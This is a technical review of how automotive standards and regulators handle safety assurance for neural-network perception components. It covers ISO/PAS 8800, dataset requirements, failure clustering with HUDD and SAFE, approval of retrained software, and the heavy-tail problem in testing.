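ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It also applies to AI that does not interpret the car's surroundings. For example, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) combines ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 for a system that estimates a battery's remaining charge, without needing ISO 21448.

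ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. (*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists hazard identification as part of the standard's lifecycle, but ISO's introduction excludes hazard analysis.) This division of work assumes that engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this assumption is false for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but may ask a person to take over.

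ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 would not normally cover a distraction warning in a car that a person drives. ISO/TS 5083 could cover the same gaze detector if a Level 3 car used it to check whether the person was ready to take over.

### Revisions under way

ISO is revising three of the five documents. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft for the third edition of ISO 26262, went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026. It still excludes "nominal performance", so ISO 26262 will still have the gap that ISO 21448 fills. The new edition exempts systems already in production but covers changes to them, and engineers must adapt the safety process to the size of the change. Retraining a network in a car already on sale would presumably count as a change. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would be published in 2027.

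The revision of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is at an earlier stage and has been a working draft since July 2026.

According to ISO's record of the document, ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. A PAS, or publicly available specification, ranks below a full International Standard. ISO first considered splitting the document into several PAS parts, but abandoned the proposed second part in March. On 7 October 2026 it instead registered two projects for full standards, both titled *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define the concepts, and Part 2 will set requirements for every kind of AI. Later parts can add detail for machine learning.

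Work on two technical reports began in June 2026, according to the German standards body DIN. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* will give examples. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* could give assessors agreed ways to measure results, which don't yet exist for clusters of failures.

### The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins (2025) restates many of the requirements of PD ISO/PAS 8800 in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for BSI, the British standards body. Engineers do the work in seven main parts and go back to earlier ones as they learn more.

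1. **Safety requirements.** Engineers define the inputs that the AI system must handle and turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists safety analyses and weaknesses found in use among the recommended sources, so a cluster of failures can lead to a new requirement.
2. **Data.** Engineers look for weaknesses in the datasets, identify their root causes and write dataset requirements to counter them.
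3. **Architecture.** They justify the type of AI they have chosen and add protective measures where it may fail, such as a check that rejects images that are too dark.
4. **Verification and validation.** Verification tests the AI against its own requirements. Validation tests whether it meets the safety requirements that the vehicle places on it once it is part of the larger system.
5. **Safety analysis.** Engineers work out which wrong outputs could violate a safety requirement, and why. ISO/PAS 8800 has a subclause on safety analysis based on test results, which is the most natural place for HUDD and SAFE.
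6. **Assurance argument.** Engineers connect each safety claim to the evidence from the other parts.
7. **Operation.** They collect data from cars in use, review the argument periodically and retrain the network if necessary.

An August 2024 ISO draft also includes heatmaps ("attention or saliency maps") in an annex of example measures. The annex is informative, so heatmaps are optional.

### A stop sign, from requirement to evidence

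Hawkins works through the example of a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. The table shows the requirement to detect stop signs at each level, from the vehicle down to the data.

| Level | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car may miss only a set number of stop signs per 1,000 miles | Vehicle safety analysis |
| Network within the car | It detects stop signs within 80 metres, in the correct place, in 95% of frames | Analysis of frame rate, braking and how the car combines frames |
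| Network performance | Its mean average precision is at least 0.90 | Test results, and a justification for the 0.90 |
| Robustness | It keeps that score in rain, fog, glare and other listed conditions | A test with increasing haze |
| Data | The images cover every viable combination of those conditions | A count of images per condition, with synthetic images to fill gaps |

Mean average precision is a single score that reflects missed signs, false detections and how accurately the network locates each sign. A good result on one of these can make up for a bad result on another, so engineers have to show that a score of 0.90 satisfies the separate safety requirements. Hawkins describes how to do this but does not do it.

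The 95% requirement can hide a cluster of failures. It allows a network to miss each sign in a few frames, which is acceptable because the car sees the sign in many others. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, it also allows a network to miss five out of 100 signs completely, as long as it detects the rest in every frame. Those five might all be partly covered by branches. A requirement for each sign, or for each known group of difficult signs, would rule this out.

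Hawkins also limits false detections, apparently to 1% of frames, though the wording is ambiguous. At 20 frames per second, a 1% rate would mean falsely detecting a stop sign every five seconds on average, so the car must wait for several consistent frames before it brakes.

The data requirement is hard to meet. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. The example dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 images per kind. Even if only three quarters of the combinations were viable, the average kind of sign would have fewer images than combinations. Engineers can fill some gaps with synthetic images, but they must also show that those images are realistic.

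The photographs come from Germany, although the car is meant for British roads. The engineers in Hawkins's example remove signs that do not apply in Britain. Another requirement is that the dataset contain an equal number of images of every sign in the British regulations, which is impossible with the 43 classes of German signs. The example does not resolve this, but it shows that a written requirement can reveal missing data that an accuracy score would not.

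People who did not develop the network assemble a separate dataset to verify it, with extra images of extreme conditions and difficult combinations. They then add haze until the network fails. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The requirement covers heavy fog, so an assessor would still need to know how thick a real fog that level corresponds to. If the network cannot cope with heavy fog, Hawkins suggests changing the requirements so that the system operates only in fog up to a certain thickness.

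### Treating a dataset as a safety component

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2025), presents a more general framework based on ISO/PAS 8800. It treats a dataset much like a physical component. Engineers write requirements for the dataset, then design, build, check and maintain it. The requirements draw on properties listed in ISO/PAS 8800, including completeness, accuracy, representativeness, traceability and independence.

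Abbaspour and colleagues describe four established methods for finding weaknesses in a dataset:

- A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data. For the gaze detector, these might prompt the questions of whether there are no faces turned to the left, or whether eyes looking straight ahead have the wrong label.
- Fault tree analysis starts from a harmful event and works back to possible causes, such as too few images of pedestrians.
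- Failure mode and effects analysis starts from a possible fault in the data, such as a labelling error, and works forward to its effects.
- System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe interactions, including those in the process that trains the network.

A HAZOP starts from what the dataset should contain, so it can reveal gaps that clustering cannot. For example, someone applying the guide word "no" may ask about turned heads even if the test set has none. Clustering can reveal failures that nobody thought to ask about, such as those on faces with visible teeth.

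Independence means that information must not leak from one dataset to another. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of consecutive video frames, one in the training set and the next in the test set. They also cite research on two public driving datasets whose training and test sets include the same places. When researchers separated the sets by location, the measured performance of networks that draw road maps fell significantly.

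Some of the framework's own checks are less demanding. One example requires at least 10,000 annotated images. Software can easily check this, but 10,000 nearly identical images would pass. Abbaspour and colleagues do not test whether networks trained on data prepared this way are safer. They point out that checks on datasets have to keep pace with rapid development, which will be difficult if each retraining requires a new analysis.

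### What an assessor would want from each step

The requirements that Hawkins restates do not mention clustering, so engineers would have to explain how HUDD or SAFE helps to meet them. The middle column of the table below summarises the text of ISO/PAS 8800, except where another standard is named. The right-hand column is an inference about the records an assessor would want.

| Step | In the standards | Inferred record |
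|---|---|---|
| Find failures | Every test case has pass/fail criteria, and the tests cover the specified inputs | Each failure's image, origin, correct answer, output, tolerance and network version |
| Cluster them | Engineers analyse the safety of the AI's outputs | The cluster or noise label of every failure, with the software's version and settings |
| Inspect the clusters | Engineers record known weaknesses and the inputs affected, and report them to the vehicle's developers | A hazard judgement for each cluster, with the reasons and the name of the person who made it |
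| Select new images | Dataset requirements address weaknesses that could violate a safety requirement | A link from each cluster to a dataset requirement and to the images selected for it |
| Label them | Accuracy is one of the dataset's safety properties | An estimate of the labelling error rate |
| Retrain | ISO 26262 requires configuration and change management | The exact data, code, starting weights and reason for the change |
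| Test again | Engineers verify the AI against its safety requirements; independence is a dataset property | Results on fresh test data, for each cluster, with a count of negative flips |
| Use on the road | The dataset process takes account of weaknesses found in use | A list of events that trigger a new analysis |

The hazard judgement is the record furthest from what HUDD and SAFE produce, since neither method uses any information about the rest of the car. For HUDD's cluster of heads turned fully to the right, an entry might look like this (the details are invented):

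- **Suspected trigger:** The driver looks out of the right-hand window.
- **Evidence:** The network corrects its answer when engineers turn the simulated head back by 15 degrees and change nothing else.
- **Effect on the car:** The distraction warning stays silent.
- **Hazard:** The car continues towards an obstacle that the driver has not noticed.
- **Decision:** The warning system treats any head beyond a certain angle as turned away from the road.
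- **Open question:** HUDD found no cluster for heads turned to the left, so engineers must test those separately.

A supplier such as IEE could fill in the first two lines, but it would need the carmaker's help with the hazard and the effect on the car. ISO 26262 sets requirements for dividing work between companies, and ISO 21448 has a section on it.

To keep labels accurate, Hawkins trains the people who label the images and checks a random sample of their work. If a second person checked 300 of the gaze detector's 1,615 selected images and found no mistakes, engineers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels were wrong. This check would not help with eyes looking straight ahead, because both people would have to choose from the same eight labels, none of which fits. An assessor would also want to see the labelling instructions and any images that people found impossible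 to label.

The published experiments lack independent test data because the researchers reused the test set that had supplied the failures. Its images never entered the training set, but they influenced which new images were added to it. In Hawkins's terms, this made them development data, and the final test would need a new set from people outside the development team. For the gaze detector, the test images would ideally also come from a source other than UnityEyes.

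Version control has to include the clusters, because even their number can change from one trained network to the next, so a name like "cluster 7" is ambiguous without a record of the run that produced it. A stable description, such as a range of head angles, would let engineers follow the same weakness across versions.

Abbaspour and colleagues warn that retraining can unpredictably affect properties that engineers have already verified. It would therefore be reasonable to repeat all the tests after every retraining, not only those for the clusters it was meant to fix. A new analysis would also be sensible when, for example, the camera changes, the operational design domain widens, an output class is added, or failures on the road match no existing cluster.

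### Confidence in a tool that can miss a group of failures

ISO 26262 also requires engineers to consider the effects of errors in their software tools. They first ask whether a tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. If it could, they rate their confidence that someone would catch the error. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*, a manual for a testing tool, defines ratings of high, medium and low. High confidence gives tool confidence level 1, which requires no further work. Medium confidence gives level 2 and low confidence gives level 3, and for both the engineers must qualify the tool, which means showing that it is suitable for its task.

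They can do this in several ways, such as evaluating how the developers built the tool or relying on experience from earlier use. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a third way, running the tool on test cases. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) says that many machine-learning tools will probably need level 2 or 3, because other checks rarely reveal their errors, and that their complexity could make qualification difficult.

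The level for HUDD or SAFE would depend on how engineers use it. If they use the clusters only to choose images for retraining, a missed group means that the network does not improve on those images. A thorough, independent test should reveal this, so level 1 or 2 seems defensible. But if they use the clusters as their list of unsafe situations, a missed group never reaches the hazard analysis, and there may be no later check to catch the omission. That points to level 3. (This classification is an inference, not text from the standard.)

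For the same reason, a carmaker could not simply rely on someone else's certificate for the tool. Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* stresses that qualification is valid only for a specific use and that the user has final responsibility. It calls boasts about "certified tools" a marketing hoax.

Tool qualification may also miss the main problem. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*, engineers evaluate a tool by what could happen if it malfunctions. But DBSCAN is working as designed when it discards a small group of failures as noise, so engineers could prove that the software has no bugs and still lose the group. The same distinction separates ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in the car, from ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

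ISO/PAS 8800 does not clearly close this gap. It has a clause on confidence in the tools that engineers use to develop AI, and Tudoor's *Tool management for compliance functional safety SOTIF AI and cybersecurity standards* recommends the ISO 26262 procedure for these tools. But the scope that ISO published excludes specific guidelines for tools that use AI methods. SAFE is such a tool because it relies on the neural network VGG16.

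Engineers could qualify a clustering tool by planting failures with known causes and checking whether it finds them, as Attaoui and colleagues did in their 2023 comparison. None of their pipelines did well on the rarest causes, so such a test would support using the tool to find common causes, but not to show that no rare ones remain.

Running a second clustering method would help somewhat. In the same comparison, the versions based on VGG16 and Inception-V3 missed 15% and 18% of the rarer causes. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same cause about 3% of the time. But both networks were trained on similar everyday photographs, so their misses probably overlap. It is safer to test every important condition in the operational design domain, including heads turned to the left, whether or not a cluster points to it.

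## Approval of vehicles and of retrained software

Following ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 does not by itself give a carmaker permission to sell a car. In the EU and many other markets, a public authority grants that permission. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator acts when a defect appears.

| Route | Who judges the car | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Following a voluntary standard | The company itself | Usually none, though the records can serve as evidence |
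| Assessor's certificate | A firm that the company hires | Usually none, though a customer's contract may require it |
| Type approval | A public authority, with a test organisation called a technical service | The carmaker may sell every car of that type |
| Self-certification in the United States | The carmaker | The carmaker may sell without asking, but must recall cars that have a safety defect |

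Voluntary standards still influence type approval. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Anyone who assesses a driving system under these rules must be competent in ISO 26262 and in the forerunner of ISO 21448. The rules name no standard on machine learning, so an assessor could meet this requirement without having examined a neural network.

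### The UN rules on automated driving

Governments write common vehicle rules at a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task under specified conditions. The rules exist as two texts because governments belong to two different treaties.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States and China. It binds carmakers only once a country writes it into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's type approvals.

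Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives member governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. (UN News (2026) reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which does not fit the notice.)

According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), carmakers will have to run audited safety processes, carry out credible tests, and present structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The benchmark is a competent human driver. Carmakers must also monitor and report on the system's performance in use.

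Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the rules set no single performance figure. A pedestrian detector therefore has no fixed detection rate to reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told governments that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case (much the same as an assurance case) and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests.

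This approach suits neural networks in one respect, since a short list of tests would cover few of the situations where they fail. But the outcome then depends on how well an authority can judge a long argument. In September 2026, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no instructions for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

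The regulation also seems to lack rules written for end-to-end networks. In October 2026, Japan proposed that governments first list the problems these networks raise and then decide whether the networks need separate requirements. Its concerns include how hard it is to reproduce a network's behaviour and to find the root cause after an accident.

### Driver assistance

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while a person remains responsible for driving. It has been in force since 22 September 2024. The regulation has sections on validating the system, monitoring it in use, identifying its software and extending an approval after a modification. It also requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention, a task well suited to a gaze detector.

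Gaze also matters under Regulation No. 185 when a system hands control back to a person. Canada, three European countries and a road-safety group have proposed a clearer test of whether that person is "suitably engaged". The test would accept a gaze at any of several areas relevant to driving, instead of only one. A supplier whose network outputs eight fixed directions would have to work out which ones count.

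### The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles

The EU has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. They cover vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a predefined route, and automated valet parking. The rules limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for the removal of that limit for valet parking.

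A carmaker needs a certificate from the approval authority for its safety management system. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority also checks the carmaker's safety analysis and performs or witnesses tests on a track and on the road. Simulation can add evidence but cannot replace the physical tests, and the carmaker must show that its simulator matches reality in the simulated scenarios.

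The European Commission defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher overall than with a human driver in comparable situations. Carmakers must avoid such a risk both on average and in each safety-relevant scenario. The second requirement could expose a group of failures that a good average would hide, but only if someone has defined a scenario narrow enough to isolate the group. A scenario called "pedestrian crosses the road" would still average results for people in full view with results for people half hidden by parked cars.

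After approval, the carmaker must report as follows:

- It notifies authorities without delay of any collision that causes an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold while the system is driving.
- It reports certain other events within a month, such as driving outside the operational design domain.
- Each year, it shows that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before approval.

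The provision closest to machine learning requires carmakers to document their data processing "if continuous learning algorithms are implemented". This seems to mean systems that keep learning while in use. The networks that HUDD and SAFE analyse have fixed weights between updates, so the provision probably does not apply to them. The regulation still covers their errors, because its definition of operational safety includes hazards from false and missed detections.

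### How the AI Act treats vehicles

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes duties on high-risk AI systems, including requirements for data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and robustness. It exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws, such as a pedestrian detector in a car, from most of these duties. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

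A carmaker therefore does not need a separate approval under the AI Act for its detector. The Act's effect on vehicles depends on what the Commission adds to the approval rules. The March 2026 amendment adds no requirements for training data, and its preamble does not mention the Act.

### China's mandatory standard

China's government published a compulsory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not rely on a person to do so. If nobody responds to a Level 3 car's request, the car must bring itself to a state of minimum risk.

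China helped to draft the UN rules, which require safety management and monitoring after sale, and used them as the basis for its own. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) lists China's additions as safety baselines for each level of automation, user training to prevent overreliance, and standardised test scenarios. None of these is specific to machine learning.

Standardised scenarios make results easier to compare between carmakers, but developers also know what the test will contain. A network could improve on those scenarios and still perform poorly on a group of pedestrians that none of them includes.

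### Self-certification in the United States

US carmakers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and they do not need approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls. The federal standards contain no general performance test for automated driving and do not require a safety management system.

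NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026, which is due to run for a year. The proposed topics include safety management, the safety case, testing methods, and data monitoring and reporting, so they overlap with the UN rules, but they do not include a chapter on machine learning.

Binding changes have been narrower. In September 2025, NHTSA announced three rulemakings to adapt existing standards, such as those for windscreen wipers and lights, to vehicles without manual controls. These would remove obstacles to selling driverless cars but would not set a test for how well the cars recognise pedestrians. Reporting after sale has relied on a separate 2021 order that required companies to disclose certain crashes involving automated driving.

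### A retrained pedestrian detector

Suppose a supplier finds that its detector often misses people whose legs are hidden behind parked cars. It retrains the network on new images and sends the new weights to a carmaker. The carmaker uses the detector for emergency braking in an ordinary car and for driving in a driverless shuttle approved in the EU.

Installing retrained weights counts as a software update under *UN Regulation No. 156*, even though the program code has not changed. The regulation defines software as "digital data and instruction", and weights are data.

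Not every update needs a new approval. According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the EU's printing of the same text, the carmaker has to consider three questions:

1. Do entries in the documents submitted for approval need to change?
2. Do the earlier test results no longer cover the vehicle?
3. Does a change to the vehicle's functions affect its approval?

For the detector, the documents may need little change, since the car still brakes for pedestrians in the same conditions. The question about test results is much harder, because retraining can alter every weight and cause negative flips. On a strict reading, every retraining would require new tests, since a braking test with the old weights cannot establish with certainty how the car will perform with the new ones. A looser reading would accept the old results if the carmaker could show that performance had not fallen. The three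 questions do not specify how much evidence that would take.

### Who decides

The carmaker answers these questions first. If it concludes that the update does not affect the approval, it records its reasons and can install the new weights without asking the approval authority. If the update does affect the approval, the carmaker applies to the authority for an extension or a new approval, as Zastrow (2021) shows in slides for the carmaker Stellantis.

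An authority could therefore be unaware of a retraining it would have wanted to examine. Its main safeguard is overseeing the carmaker's update process. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency reviews the process documents and interviews the people involved, according to its *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can check at any time whether the carmaker still complies. Such an audit can establish that engineers assess every update, but not that they assessed a particular retraining correctly.

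Under the update regulation, only the vehicle manufacturer or its representative can apply for approval. The supplier still has to provide most of the evidence, because the manufacturer may not have the training images or know how the failures were grouped. The EU's 2026 amendment requires manufacturers to make arrangements with every organisation involved in developing the driving system, so that each one's safety management meets the rules.

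This division of roles could change. In October 2026, the UK set out how authorities might approve a driving system separately from the car, as they already do for tyres and lights. A supplier could then avoid a new assessment for each car model that uses its system. The UK also listed drawbacks, including unclear legal responsibility and the risk that suppliers withhold information. The idea applies to complete driving systems, so a supplier of one detector would probably still depend on its customer for approval.

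### What the carmaker must repeat

For every update, the carmaker records its purpose, the systems it may affect, and whether those systems still meet their approval requirements. The carmaker must also record confirmation that the update has passed verification and validation. Neither the three approval questions nor this record specifies which tests the carmaker must run. A carmaker might test the update only on scenes with people behind parked cars, and would then miss any negative flips elsewhere.

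The update regulation also requires a process for finding other systems that depend on the updated one. If the distraction warning becomes more sensitive when the detector detects a pedestrian, engineers would also need to test the warning after retraining the detector.

If an authority considered the old emergency braking results invalid, it would probably want at least the pedestrian braking tests repeated. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan that would make this decision easier. For emergency braking and several other functions, carmakers would have to give the test organisation information on the hardware and software that influence performance. Engineers could then see which version of the detector a test result applies to.

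The rules for the shuttle are more demanding. The minimum collision tests include a pedestrian who stands still, crosses at 5 km/h, walks along the lane or swerves within it, but not one whose legs are hidden. The authority can add that scenario and has good reason to, because the general requirements mention obstructed pedestrians. Repeating only the minimum tests could show that the shuttle still passes them, but not that the retraining worked.

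The carmaker may also have to report the failure group. If it modifies the shuttle to fix a new and significant safety issue involving an unreasonable risk, it must tell the authorities within a month and describe any scenario it had not anticipated. The engineers would need to state the conditions in words, such as "pedestrians visible only above the waist between parked vehicles", because a folder of similar images would not be enough.

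Once the new weights are in use, the shuttle's event records must identify which software version was running. The carmaker can then compare events before and after the update. Collisions with pedestrians are rare, so it may take a very long time to see a difference.

Near misses are more common than crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in recorded driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That distance would not help with a pedestrian whom the detector missed. The shuttle's records might show no near miss unless another sensor had picked up the person.

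### Approving the process instead of each update

If every retraining needed a new approval, carmakers might wait months to install a fix, or save several fixes for one large update. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed to the UN's AI group that authorities instead audit a carmaker's "AI management system", covering its data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. According to the proposal, model updates would then not need a new approval.

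Approving only the retraining procedure would extend the reasoning behind the update regulation, and it would suit a company that retrains often. But a sound procedure can still produce a worse network. HUDD's experiments followed the same procedure for all six networks, yet random selection did almost as well on some of them. An authority that approved only the procedure would not learn which retraining had helped. Requiring the carmaker to submit brief before-and-after results with each update would reduce the risk of accepting a worse network, without requiring a full approval.

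### Recalls and the Waymo cases

In the United States, the carmaker could install the retrained detector without seeking approval, as long as the car still met the federal standards. But if the missed pedestrians amounted to a safety defect, the carmaker would have to notify NHTSA within five working days of reaching that conclusion and carry out a recall. It could send the remedy wirelessly, but the update would still count as a recall, even if every car already had the new software.

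In 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, carried out recalls over how its cars behaved in construction zones and responded to police directions. These failures were found in use and corrected across the fleet with software updates, but the recalls do not establish that a neural network was at fault or that Waymo retrained one. A car might enter a closed lane because it failed to detect a cone, because its map was out of date, or because its planning software chose the wrong path. Engineers could respond by changing ordinary code or by keeping the cars away from such places.

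The EU's approval rules require a driverless vehicle to respond to both road works and police officers. The on-road tests include temporary lane changes marked by cones and a stop ordered by an officer, where these fall within the vehicle's operational design domain. An authority would therefore check this behaviour before sale, whereas NHTSA normally becomes involved after a problem has appeared. The EU tests might still have missed the particular failures, since a car that obeys one officer on a clear day can misread another at night.

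NHTSA does not approve a remedy before the company installs it, although it can investigate afterwards if the remedy seems inadequate. A company can therefore correct a dangerous fault quickly, but when it installs the update, the main evidence that the update works and has not caused new failures is the company's own testing.

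## The safety argument from a retrained network, premise by premise

A carmaker that has found, grouped and retrained on a network's failures could argue that the new network is safe enough to use on these grounds:

1. The search found every kind of failure that matters.
2. Each cluster has one cause, and engineers understand it.
3. Retraining removed that cause.
4. Nothing else got worse.
5. The remaining failure rate is tolerable.

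A large enough test of the finished network could in principle establish the last premise without the other four. If the network rarely fails on a representative sample of the driving conditions it will be used in, the carmaker doesn't need to know why earlier versions failed. The other premises matter because such a test is usually too large to run, so the carmaker has to rely partly on the failures it found and fixed.

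Premise 2 is doubtful because the images in a cluster can share a visible feature that did not cause the failures. Premise 4 requires a count of negative flips, which the HUDD and SAFE papers do not report.

### Failures too rare for testing to find

Philip Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. Both drive a billion test miles, and engineers then fix every kind of surprise that occurred.

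| | Car with few kinds of surprise | Car with many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds that occur during the test | All, about ten times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

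The second car is hardly any safer after a billion miles and about a thousand fixes because its surprises have a "heavy tail", in which each kind is too rare to matter by itself but together they account for most of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a tail could defeat any simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. HUDD and SAFE follow a similar cycle, since they work only on failures that testing has already revealed.

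Nobody has shown which of the two cars real ones resemble, and Koopman's 2018 slides put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". Koopman is less hopeful in the more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, expecting that developers will not solve the problem through training in the foreseeable future. One reason is that a surprise can come from ordinary things. A person resting a hand on a stop sign's pole and a road worker holding up a stop sign look much alike, but the car should respond to them differently. A gaze detector encounters far less variety than a driverless taxi, so its tail is probably shorter, but it still has to handle every face, hairstyle, pair of glasses and angle of sunlight.

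### Coverage, estimates and monitoring

One way to deal with the heavy tail is to list the conditions that matter and test them all. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) separates "known unknowns", which are unseen examples similar enough to known ones for software to work out their labels, from "unknown unknowns", which are all other unseen examples. Engineers would argue that nearly every case relevant to safety is either a known example or a known unknown. If so, errors on everything else would not affect safety.

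That argument depends on the list of conditions being complete, and the tests cannot show that it is. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) uses a model of two planets to illustrate this problem. If a third planet exists, the model's predictions will be wrong, and engineers will have to rebuild the model to include it.

Engineers can also estimate how much they have not yet found. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics, uses the number of causes that have occurred exactly once:

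share of future failures with a new cause ≈ causes seen exactly once / failures examined

Suppose engineers work out the causes of 500 failures and 40 of those causes occur only once. About 8% of future failures should then have a cause that nobody has seen. If the network fails on 4% of images, it should fail on about 0.32% of images from unseen causes, which is 32 times a target of 1 in 10,000.

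The estimate easily distinguishes Koopman's two cars. The car with 100 kinds of surprise would have almost none that occurred only once. About 990 of the other car's 1,000 surprises would have occurred only once, so about 99% of its future surprises would be new.

This estimate needs the number of causes that occurred just once, which is hard to get from HUDD's or SAFE's clusters. SAFE's clustering algorithm discards isolated failures as noise, and HUDD tends to merge them into larger groups. An engineer who counted only SAFE's clusters would find no cause that had occurred just once, and might conclude that no causes remained undiscovered. Someone would have to go through the noise images and assign causes to them. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide the causes, for example whether "turned head" and "turned head with glasses" count as one cause or two. It applies only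 to conditions like those of the test.

Another method, capture-recapture, estimates the total number of causes from the overlap between two searches. If one search finds 20 causes, the other finds 15 and they have 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. Together the searches have found 25, so about five remain. This works only if the searches are independent. If two clustering methods tend to miss the same causes, their results will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

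The last reply is to keep looking for failures after the cars are on sale. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe an argument in which the company monitors unusual situations and responds to near misses before a similar situation causes harm. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), UL 4600 requires both this feedback and measurements called safety performance indicators. Suppliers are also building tools for this work. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a system that uses generative AI to find rare driving failures and turn them into targeted training.

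Monitoring works well if there are few kinds of failure. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would meet 100 of Koopman's surprises in that time. The company would soon have seen most kinds if there were only 100. If there were 100,000, nearly every surprise would still be new, so the company would learn its failure rate but barely reduce it.

Koopman and colleagues add that the argument has to cover surprises that affect many cars at once. A power cut, for example, could disrupt a whole city's driverless taxis on the same evening, before engineers could learn from the first case.

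### Using the same test set twice

HUDD and SAFE score the retrained network on the same test set whose failures guided the choice of new images, which can inflate the score. Similarly, if a teacher sets homework on the topics a class got wrong in an exam and then repeats that exam, the marks will probably improve more than they would on a new exam.

Suppose a network has 100 equally common kinds of rare failure, and the test set contains 60 of them. Retraining eliminates 80% of the failures of those 60 kinds and none of the others. Failures on the old test set then fall by 80%, but failures across all 100 kinds fall by only 48%.

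SAFE is designed for this outcome. Attaoui and colleagues explain that it leaves out new images whose causes of failure did not occur in the test set, because those images would not raise the test score. They justify this by assuming that the test set represents the real world. If it does not, SAFE leaves out the images that would have shown this. Fahmy and colleagues do not mention the reuse of the test set when they discuss the limits of their HUDD experiments.

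Random selection made no use of the test failures, so reuse could not have inflated its results in this way. The doubt about the published gain therefore applies mainly to the margins by which HUDD and SAFE beat random selection, which were at most 2.08 and 5.34 percentage points respectively.

The effect is probably small for the gaze detector, because its test set is so large that any cause common enough to form a cluster would almost certainly recur in a new set from the same simulator. The head-pose result is more doubtful because all 2,825 test images show one face. HUDD beat random selection by 1.83 percentage points, or about 50 images, and the clusters may partly reflect that face's particular features.

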